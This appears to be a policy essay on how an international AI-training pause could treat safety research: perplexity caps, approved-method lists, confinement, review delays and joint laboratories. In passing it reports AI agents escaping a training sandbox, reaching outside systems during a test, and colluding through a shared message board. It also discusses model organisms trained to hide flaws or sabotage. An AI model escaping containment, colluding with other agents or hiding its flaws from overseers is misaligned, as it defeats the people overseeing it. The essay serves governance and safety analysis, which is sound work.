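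Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models. The other columns follow from them, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40 percent |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 percent |
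| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 percent |

Companies could cross his first limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then said in a statement that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations. In it, OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

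Perplexity has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs much better than they can forecast particular skills. They also measure it throughout training, so an inspector could stop a run as it approached the limit, which a capability test given only at the end would not allow. But nobody can tell from a score what a model will be able to do. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know which ones to expect at 0.68.

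### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each company tests on its own text and trains on its own mix of data. OpenAI measured its scores on its internal code, which outsiders cannot see.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, make comparison harder still. Suppose one company's tokenizer divides a text of 1,200 bytes into 300 tokens and another's divides it into 400. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 and the second's is 0.60, both add up to 240 over the whole text. The models predict the text equally well, though the second appears to be much better. Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

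bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score about 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when his company reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The number was directly comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test text and both companies use the same tokenizer. To use the measure for a treaty, an authority would need its own secret texts and access to every model.

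The omission of reasoning is more serious, because chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, while the highest score among models that do not reason has risen by only 6. This suggests that a perplexity limit would miss a large share of the gains, though not necessarily 8 of every 14 points, because reasoning models also benefit from better pretraining and developers have put less effort into models that do not reason. In a pause that limited only perplexity, a company could keep its pretrained model and improve it for years by reinforcement learning.

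Another weakness of perplexity is that it does not measure performance on any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection by Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. As an invented example, suppose two models each choose between two continuations ten times. The first is right nine times, each time giving its choice a probability of 0.9, but the tenth time it gives the correct continuation a probability of only 0.001. Its log-perplexity is 0.79. The second is right seven times and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. Its log-perplexity is 0.63, which is better, although it makes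 three times as many mistakes.

A company could exploit this in a pause, because a ceiling would make it want bad scores instead of good ones. An engineer could worsen a model's perplexity by exaggerating the differences between its probabilities, which would make it overconfident. The model's first choice at each token would stay the same, so it could work as well as before. Inspectors could undo this by readjusting the model's confidence before they measured it. They would have more trouble with a company that left programming code out of pretraining, stayed under the ceiling when tested on code, and taught the model to program afterwards.

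Finally, Pachocki notes that text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, small improvements in the score would correspond to large gains in intelligence. A limit set there would have to be very precise, and ordinary measurement error could matter.

A capability limit based on perplexity, set near the level of today's leading models, would block very little safety research, since safety researchers rarely pretrain models that capable. A limit on task performance would affect more of their work, because some model organisms need agent skills and training against reward hacking can make a model better at programming. Neither limit is enough alone, but they are useful together because perplexity can limit newly pretrained models, while task tests with a fixed allowance for reasoning can limit models that researchers have only post-trained.

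### A list of approved methods

Scher and colleagues call their list of approved methods the "AI Technique Whitelist". They define methods broadly to include network architecture, the optimizer, the tokenizer, data selection and generation, and how developers divide a training run among chips. They exclude prompting because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Inspectors who compare the training code with the list also have to confirm that this code is what ran. One verification method in the draft is to repeat some of the declared computation and see whether the results match.

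This condition protects against the kind of relabeling that could do the most lasting damage. A company that finds a training algorithm ten times as efficient can use it in every later run, so the algorithm is worth far more than any model trained during the experiment. A fixed list of approved methods would prevent the company from testing such an algorithm at medium scale under an exemption. The company could still apply approved methods to better data, for example by writing thousands of new programming problems for reinforcement learning. Whether that counts as a new method of data generation would depend on how specifically the technical body described each entry on the list.

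The list would also delay new safety techniques, such as weight-sparse training, until someone added them. Natural language autoencoders combine familiar techniques in an unfamiliar arrangement, so an inspector might reasonably decide either that the list covers them or that it doesn't. The technical body could add both, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and either might suspect that the other wanted a safety technique approved for its effect on capability. Researchers could develop new methods below the monitored threshold, where the list does not apply, but the ban on research into more efficient training would still apply there.

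### Confinement and publication

Confinement allows a company to train a model but not to benefit from using it. To have much effect, the condition would have to restrict internal use as well as public release. A company could keep a model in its own data center and still have it write code, label data or advise on the next experiment. It could also train another model on the confined model's answers, which would transfer some of its abilities even without a copy of its parameters. The rule would therefore have to cover the model's outputs and allow only the tests the researchers had declared.

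Inspectors can check fairly easily that a model's weights have stayed on a particular cluster. They would find it harder to verify that no engineer has used the model for anything other than the authorized research, because they would need records of every session. Even with those records, the researchers would remember what worked and could apply it when the pause ended.

Confinement would also make replication harder. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 model organisms are useful largely because other groups can download them and test new tools. If the originals had to stay on one cluster, every other group would have to apply for access or train its own versions, which would mean more training and more flawed models.

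A publication requirement could address the knowledge researchers keep from exempted work. If a group must publish its code, data and results within a year, a company cannot use an exemption to build up private knowledge. An authority can easily check whether a report has appeared, but not whether it is complete. A company might describe its safety results fully and omit the technique that made the model train faster.

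During a pause, however, publishing a finding about capability gives it to covert projects as well as competitors. Publication could also conflict with the rest of the MIRI draft, which bans publishing prohibited research. A group that accidentally discovered a much more efficient algorithm would have to publish it under the class conditions and keep it secret under the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up secure channels for reporting such discoveries. A workable condition could require groups to report all findings to the authority immediately through those channels and publish whatever it clears. The authority would have a deadline so that clearance did not become another license.

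Research on a company's unreleased models would be the hardest to reconcile with publication. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit four outside groups to the first phase of an independent assessment program. According to thezvi, one of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavorable. Another group, Transluce, will not be able to make its results about internal-only models public. A strict publication rule would exclude work like this from the pre-authorized class, but a rule with exceptions for trade secrets would let a relabeled project keep its most valuable findings secret.

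### Why a safety purpose does not make a run safe

These conditions limit what a company can gain from an exemption, but not all of them limit what can go wrong during the research. Good intentions don't either. In 2026, AI agents under test or in training reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test. Constantin links OpenAI's pause in September to an agent that escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment where developers let a model act. Testing a model for dangerous behavior ordinarily counts as safety work, but these tests gave capable models difficult tasks, tools and a reason to look for ways around restrictions.

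A pause on training would not have stopped the cybersecurity test, because developers can run such tests on a finished model. An exemption for safety research could make matters worse if officials assumed that well-intentioned work needed fewer precautions.

Model organisms carry an additional hazard because researchers deliberately make them misbehave. Most are fairly harmless, either because the planted flaw is something like flattery or because the model is too weak to do much. Commercial models are much stronger, but their developers have at least tried to train them to behave. A capable model organism with a dangerous aim would be neither weak nor trained to behave, so the safety of the experiment would depend on containment.

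Researchers have good scientific reasons to want such a model. A detector that finds sabotage by a clumsy model might miss it in a skilled one, and a test of human oversight is only realistic if the model can plausibly deceive the overseers. But the properties that make the experiment informative also make an escape more harmful. In the second round of AuditBench training, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to disclose their own flaws. Repeating that with a very capable agent would make it harder for the researchers overseeing it to notice that something had gone wrong. The flaw may also be broader than the researchers intended, as in emergent misalignment.

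Someone could also steal a model organism built to attack computer systems. The thief would have a ready-made tool for attacks, whatever the researchers' purpose.

The risk is much smaller if the model organism is no more capable than models anyone can download, because people who want a misbehaving model of that quality can fine-tune one for very little money. This is a reason to base permission on capability and containment instead of banning model organisms outright. It is also a reason to require containment even for some runs far below any compute ceiling, since a small fine-tune can give a very large model a dangerous aim.

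### An illustrative class

No government or organization has published a class authorization built from these conditions. The one below is invented for illustration, and its numbers are guesses that start from the MIRI draft. Researchers could begin a tier 1 or tier 2 project without waiting for a decision. A project that qualified for neither tier would go to tier 3, where an authority would decide whether it could begin.

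| Condition | Tier 1: file a notice | Tier 2: file a notice and accept inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | up to 10^22 FLOP for a language model, or 10^23 for a project's auxiliary networks | up to 10^23 FLOP |
| Starting point | a model published before the pause, or random parameters | random parameters, to repeat a published run with at most one declared change |
| Capability | no more capable than published models of the same size | log-perplexity no better than the original's, apart from chance variation |
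| Methods | any method that the research ban permits | the methods of the original run |
| Confinement | no commercial use; a model trained to misbehave has no outside connection when it uses tools | no commercial use; parameters stay in a declared facility until inspectors have tested the model |
| Publication | results within a year | results, code and logs within a year, after a check for restricted findings |

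The computation counted toward the limit would include all training since the model's last published ancestor, so that nobody could evade the limit by chaining small runs together. Auxiliary networks would qualify for the higher limit only if they output activations and never run with the language model outside of tests. The class would lift the limits on computation but leave the ban on capability research in place. If a finished model was more capable than its tier allowed, the researchers would have to report it and block access to it, even while they disputed the measurement.

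Below 10^22 FLOP, tier 1 is stricter than the MIRI draft, which requires neither notice nor containment at that scale. A government might prefer to drop the notice requirement, because inspectors do not watch small clusters and could rarely detect that a notice had not been filed. The containment rule is more important, though it too would depend largely on whether researchers were willing to obey the law.

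Perplexity is most reliable in Tier 2 because a repeated run has the same tokenizer as the original and nearly the same data, so the scores are directly comparable. Inspectors could estimate normal variation from sets of models that differ only in their random seeds, like those van der Wal and colleagues trained. A score clearly better than the original's would suggest that someone had secretly used a better algorithm or better data.

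### Five projects

| Project | Computation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | tier 1 |
| Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a planted habit of flattery | about 2 × 10^19 FLOP | tier 1 |
| Repeat of the largest Pythia model without texts on pathogens | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | tier 2 |
| Open trillion-parameter model with stronger agent skills and a hidden aim of sabotage | below 10^22 FLOP | individual review |
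| Repeat of a leading company's reinforcement learning with one feature removed | probably above 10^23 FLOP | individual review |

The sparse autoencoder passes because it cannot do anything without the model it was trained on. A company that relabeled a capability project as an autoencoder would have to build something that outputs only activations and never use it in a product, which would defeat the project's purpose. A complete suite like the first Gemma Scope, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, stays under the limit for auxiliary networks, so inspectors would not have to decide whether 2,000 autoencoders count as one run or many.

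The flattering Llama also passes, and its makers may publish it for other groups to test. Suppose a company uses tier 1 to fine-tune the same Llama into a better programming assistant and calls the project a study of reward hacking. The company may not sell the result, and it has to lock the model away if it is better than other published models of its size. If it is no better, the company has gained little. The company can still learn which training data worked, and it might withhold that from its report. But the MIRI draft already lets anyone do small experiments of this kind without permission, so the class would not create this opportunity.

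The Pythia repeat qualifies for tier 2 because the filter is its only change and inspectors have the original code and data for comparison. A company could try to use the filter for capability research by removing badly written text along with text about pathogens. Inspectors could check a sample of the removed documents, and if the cleaner data made the model noticeably better, the improvement would probably show up in its perplexity. If the group also wanted to try a new optimizer, the project would need individual review, even if the optimizer had nothing to do with capability. A repeat of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would also need individual review, because its 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP are far above the tier 2 limit. The original is public, so that run would be no more dangerous than the smaller repeat, but an inspector who missed a hidden improvement at that scale would let through a much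 stronger model.

The trillion-parameter organism has the strongest case for being safety research, but it still does not fit tier 1. It uses so little computation that the MIRI draft would let it go ahead without approval. But training it in agent skills would probably make it more capable than published models of its size, and it would then be both more capable and less trustworthy than any model people can download. A reviewer would want to know whether a weaker agent could answer the question, how the group would keep the model away from outside systems, and when the group would delete it. The project would fit tier 1 if the group skipped the agent training and planted the aim in the unmodified open model, provided that the model's tools had no outside connection.

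In the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, OpenAI would repeat months of training without the agents' shared message board. The starting model is unpublished, the run probably exceeds the limit for post-training, and the resulting model might be as capable as OpenAI's best products. Confinement would keep OpenAI from selling the new model, but the company would still get practice in large-scale reinforcement learning that its competitors could not legally get. The agents would also use tools throughout the run, so the accident under study could happen again. Under the MIRI draft, a reviewer could not approve the run if it used more than 10^23 FLOP, unless the technical body had granted a carve-out.

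Part of the question can be answered without more training. In one of the assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November, METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved checkpoints, records of what the model did during training, and monitoring logs. The same approach could show when agents began to cooperate through the message board and whether the habit grew stronger, but not whether they would have learned to cooperate without the board. A reviewer could reasonably require OpenAI to finish that analysis first, then try a smaller run without the board, and apply to repeat the full run only if the smaller one left the question open.

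## Individual review, a joint laboratory, or no exemption

Even under the illustrative class, a reviewer decides on the hardest projects. A government could instead have a reviewer decide on every safety project above the limit, let one international laboratory do all such training, or allow none of it.

### How review time adds up

Delays do the most damage when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Take a project with ten rounds of training, each of which takes two weeks to run and analyze. Without review, the group finishes in 20 weeks. If an authority spends three weeks reviewing each round, the reviews add 30 weeks and the project takes 50. With k rounds, t weeks of work per round and r weeks per review, the total is

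review of every round: k × (t + r)

one review of the whole project: k × t + r

A single review at the start would shorten the project to 23 weeks. In a two-year pause, a group could complete 52 rounds without review, 50 with one approval at the start, and 20 if it needed approval for each one.

The three weeks are invented, because the MIRI draft sets no deadline for approving a training run. Elsewhere, it gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint, five days to clarify the matter, and 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues could add a similarly short deadline for training runs, but they would have to say what happens if the reviewing office misses it. Automatic approval would let runs through unread when the office is overworked, and automatic refusal would make the deadline useless.

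Waiting times also climb steeply as an office approaches its capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and some take longer than others,

average weeks to a decision = 1 / (capacity − applications)

with both quantities counted per week. An office that can handle ten applications a week needs half a week on average if it receives eight, and two weeks if it receives nine and a half. Approving every round instead of every project would multiply the applications by ten, and an office that had coped easily before might never catch up.

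Slow review can lead to more training. Suppose a group wants to know how many documents about a hidden goal a model must see before it adopts the goal, and has 15 amounts to test. If it starts with the middle amount and trains one model at a time, each result halves the remaining range, so four runs are enough. If each run takes two weeks and needs a three-week review first, the project takes 20 weeks. The group could instead apply once, train all 15 models at the same time and finish in five weeks. At 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP per run, it would then use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10^22. If the authority approved the whole project at once, the group could do the four runs in 11 weeks.

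The chance of a refusal also grows with each round of review. If the American and the Chinese inspector in the MIRI draft each approved 90 percent of requests, independently of the other and of earlier decisions, 81 percent of single runs would pass, but only 12 percent of ten-round projects would finish without a refusal. The true figure for ten rounds would be higher, because inspectors who had approved nine rounds would probably approve the tenth.

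Approving a whole project also has a drawback, because research rarely follows its plan. The reviewer would have to approve a range of work, specifying the total FLOP, the starting models, the settings the group may vary, and the results that would require it to stop. If three of the later rounds fell outside this range and each needed a three-week amendment, the project would take 32 weeks. A wider range would mean fewer amendments but a less specific review, and if the range were wide enough, the approval would amount to a class authorization for one project.

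### What a reviewer knows that a rule does not cover

Individual review is slower, but the reviewer can examine the actual run's data, code, starting model and cluster security, and knows about recent failures elsewhere. After learning that OpenAI's agents had cooperated through a message board, a reviewer could have asked the next applicant about shared storage the same day, whereas a class authorization would first have needed an amendment. A reviewer can also negotiate conditions, such as a weaker agent or a date for deleting the model, while a rule can only admit or exclude the project.

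The review need not be slow if the reviewers already work on site. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and their draft already requires inspectors at the training facility. Inspectors who knew the cluster and the staff might approve a small change in an afternoon. But every laboratory would need its own pair, and inspectors who work beside researchers for years may start to share their views.

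A rough inequality shows when review is worth the wait:

p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that a proposed run is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous runs that reviewers catch, H is the harm a dangerous run would do, and c is the loss from delaying one run. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch half of those, review is worthwhile when the harm is more than 2,000 times the loss from the delay.

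The weak point is d, because reviewers know much more about the experiment than about what the resulting model will do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which compares proposals for AI treaties, reports that nobody yet knows how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI systems. Rewording the prompts can change the results considerably. The UK AI Security Institute says its own tests cannot certify a system as safe.

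A reviewer can seldom prove that a training run is safe or that it is dangerous, so many decisions would depend on who has the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", whereas Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, an office might have to refuse most capable model organisms, because nobody can show that a model trained to deceive is safe, and its developers could show at best that the containment would hold. If the office had to prove danger, it would have to approve nearly every application. A licensing law would therefore have to specify whether good containment counts as evidence of safety.

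### One laboratory for everyone

In some proposals, only an international institution could train models above a certain limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe three.

| Proposal | Only the joint laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge: Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and Wasil: Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | 10^24 FLOP | no figure |
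| Cass-Beggs and colleagues: international joint AI lab | a "tolerable" level of risk | an "unacceptable" level of risk |

The hidden-goal experiment and the repeat of the largest Pythia model, at around 10^22 FLOP each, would fall under neither of the laboratories that have a FLOP limit, though other rules might apply to them. A repeat of OLMo-2-7B, at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall under JAISL but not MAGIC. A repeat of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would fall under either.

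Bilge's laboratory would study the alignment problem and also develop advanced AI as safely as it could. Governments that only wanted to keep safety research going during a pause would have to give the laboratory a narrower task, such as training models only to study them.

A laboratory like this would remove most of the incentive for relabeling, because no company would own the models or leave with a better product. The participating governments could watch one another's researchers at work, and they would have one site to guard instead of dozens. Safety groups that cannot afford a large model could share one. A committee would still have to choose among outside groups applying for training time, so there would still be a queue and arguments about what counts as safety research.

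The obvious danger of a joint laboratory is concentration of power. Scher and colleagues fear that if a private company built superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A joint laboratory would answer to several governments, but the strongest models and many of the people who can train them would be in one place. A state that seized the laboratory, or a thief who copied the models, would gain a lead over everyone else.

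The laboratory would also have a reason to prolong the pause, because the pause would give it a legal monopoly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that some organizations may work to keep an agreement in force even after AI development has become safe. If governments also relied on the laboratory to tell them whether alignment had been solved, its answer could determine whether it kept its monopoly.

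Outside groups could not replicate results above the joint laboratory's limit, and independent replication has already corrected several findings. Golechha and colleagues could check Anthropic's results on other models only because they were free to train models themselves.

Physicists have faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which has no equal. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors and check each other's results, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. A joint AI laboratory could likewise employ two teams with separate code and data, at up to twice the cost. The teams would still share chips and managers, and they would probably hold many of the same opinions about which problems matter.

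Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider a joint project only for the end of the pause, listing a cautious, globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a national version, in which the United States government directly controls the development of human-level AI. The project would keep assessing how hard alignment is and stay able to turn away from rapid development. That could protect safety research inside the project, but unless the United States admitted foreign inspectors, other governments could not tell the project from an attempt to build human-level AI first.

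### What the MIRI draft says about safety research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It has no exemption for safety, alignment or interpretability, so safety research that would do either is restricted, and the rest is unaffected by the article. The article also encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling. Alignment is not on that list, and most of it would not fit there because it concerns general-purpose AI.

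How much safety research the article would prohibit depends on whether officials follow its text or the notes to it. The text covers improvements in training that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. Under the notes, the prohibition should cover all research that "might" make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A new way to stop models from cheating on programming tests would probably be legal under the text, but it might not be under the notes, since it could also make the models better at programming.

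Researchers unsure whether their work is restricted could ask the technical body's research division for a ruling, or ask it to propose moving the boundary. Organizations whose work is hard to tell from restricted research, including many alignment groups, might have to accept resident auditors from the United States and China.

The draft's rules on training are more flexible, because the technical body could grant alignment training one of its carve-outs. The draft has no standing exemption for safety research, but it does not rule one out. A true no-exemption rule would forbid anyone from training above the limit for any reason.

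### The case for a strict line

A rule without exemptions is easier to enforce physically. When developers train a model on many chips, the chips have to exchange corrections to its parameters after every step, which takes fast connections. Chips that only run a finished model exchange far less. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) explains that inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still serve customers, but training a large model on them would become very inefficient. Better methods of distributed training might defeat this measure, and an exemption certainly would, at least at the exempted site, which would need its fast connections and could use them for a prohibited training run.

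Having no exemption also makes evidence easier to interpret. If every large run is illegal, a government that discovers one in a rival country knows the rival has broken the agreement. If some are legal, the government has to find out what the run it discovered is for, possibly while the model is still training.

Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, and he would brake now because nobody knows how close the edge is. An exemption for safety research would let some cars continue, and their drivers' good intentions would not make them less likely to go over the edge.

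Opponents reply that besides time, alignment research needs computation, money, talented people and capable models to study. Twenty years of research at a fifth of the normal speed would yield four years' worth of progress, which is less than six years at full speed would yield. Opponents would rather work out which experiments are safe and then let researchers study the most capable models that people can reliably control.

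A safety team that needs more computation could petition the international body, which would provide a cluster if independent experts confirmed that the experiment required it. That might work well, but it is individual review, and a treaty with a truly strict limit on computation would not let the body approve the request.

The disagreement is about whether an AI system can be capable enough to help with the hard parts of alignment and still be controllable. If it can, allowing no exemption would deprive researchers of the best tool available; otherwise, they would lose only one that nobody could have trusted.

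A ban on research raises further problems that a limit on training does not. Scher calls verifying such a ban one of the plan's weak points. He estimates that governments might have to track about 100,000 people, including those at hardware companies, and tracking people would no longer be enough if AI systems did the research.

The ban might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Federal law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech. It might have decided the question after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

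Governments could therefore strictly limit large training runs without restricting small safety experiments. This would keep most of the advantages for verification and lose less alignment research. However, some of those experiments would make training more efficient, so governments would have to lower the limit sooner.

### What Plan A allows

*AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, instead proposes a deal between the United States and China. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan begins with a pause on capability research. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops all new training runs, probably enforced by verifying that chips only run existing models.

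Read literally, this restriction also stops safety training, because even a small fine-tune is a new training run. Researchers could still question existing models and record their activations, and the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists safety work among the permitted uses of them. The post describes the restriction more loosely, as a pause or slowdown of frontier training, which could allow small fine-tunes.

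80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which training resumes, after long negotiations, under what the plan calls total research transparency. Frontier companies would have to publish the algorithms, architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in the data centers that train leading models, while the data centers that serve customers would stay private. The plan also forbids a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems that do AI research, and aims to reach superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years.

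In this second phase, safety research hardly needs an exemption. Officials would not have to separate it from capability research, since both could continue within the same limits and would become public. A company would gain little from relabeling a capability run as safety research, because its competitors could read about the method either way. Outside scientists could also check published alignment techniques and look for dangerous practices. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want several companies in several countries to reach similar levels, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead, as a joint laboratory with a monopoly would.

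Publication also spreads capability, which the MIRI draft tries to prevent. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader objects that researchers who can communicate freely might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman. Limits on large clusters would then offer much less protection.

The plan also depends on verification that does not fully exist yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect, and monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready. If it worked, the United States could account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy computing capacity the other had built since the agreement.

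Even with all this, Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not claim that alignment research would succeed. In a reply to a reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of them concedes that it may be very hard to make AI systems philosophically competent, but hopes that many people would make progress during years of access to roughly human-level systems. Those systems would have to be built first, so the plan depends on more continued training than any exemption for safety research would allow.

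### When each option does best

In a pause of six months or a year, reviewing every run would take up much of the time. A joint laboratory would probably open too late, since Finke cites about four months as the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, and governments would also have to agree on a site, staff and rules. A class authorization or a single approval per project suits a short pause best, unless the research can wait.

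In a pause lasting decades, a few weeks per round matter much less, and there is time to build a laboratory and correct its mistakes. A strict limit may also become easier to accept, because it can be raised later. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set conditions for raising the limit in steps. Progress in alignment and interpretability could be one of those conditions. Researchers would then get larger models when everyone else did, but they would have to make that progress under the original limit.

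If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, refusing all exemptions would affect almost no safety projects. At 10^22 FLOP, it would stop ordinary university experiments. Reviewing each of these individually would overwhelm an office, so a class authorization is most useful at this limit. A joint laboratory makes sense mainly for the few projects that need far more than 10^22 FLOP.

The limit may also change during a project. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review it at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. With frequent revisions, a ten-round study could become illegal halfway through, unless its approval guaranteed the original terms until the end.

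Class authorizations require each government to believe that the other audits its own researchers honestly. The United States and China may not trust each other that much. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so one successful capabilities project relabeled as exempt research could change who is ahead. A strict limit with no exemption is the easiest rule for governments that distrust each other to check. Joint inspection of individual runs can also work between rivals, though either side can use its veto to obstruct research it dislikes.

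A joint laboratory lets rivals watch each other, but a country that withdrew would take home everything its researchers had learned there. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four, so that members could still respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

Finally, the options differ in how well they cope with a mistaken approval. For a sparse autoencoder, the harm H in the inequality above is so small that review is not worth any delay. For a capable agent trained to commit sabotage, H may be large enough to justify waiting for even a mediocre reviewer. But reviewers miss some dangerous runs, and the expected harm from those is p × (1 − d) × H. If a single mistake could produce a system that nobody can control, that expected harm remains enormous even with excellent reviewers. Moving the run to a joint laboratory then helps only if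 containment is better there. In that case, granting no exemption is the safest choice during the pause, unless the research would reduce the danger afterwards by more than the exemption adds.
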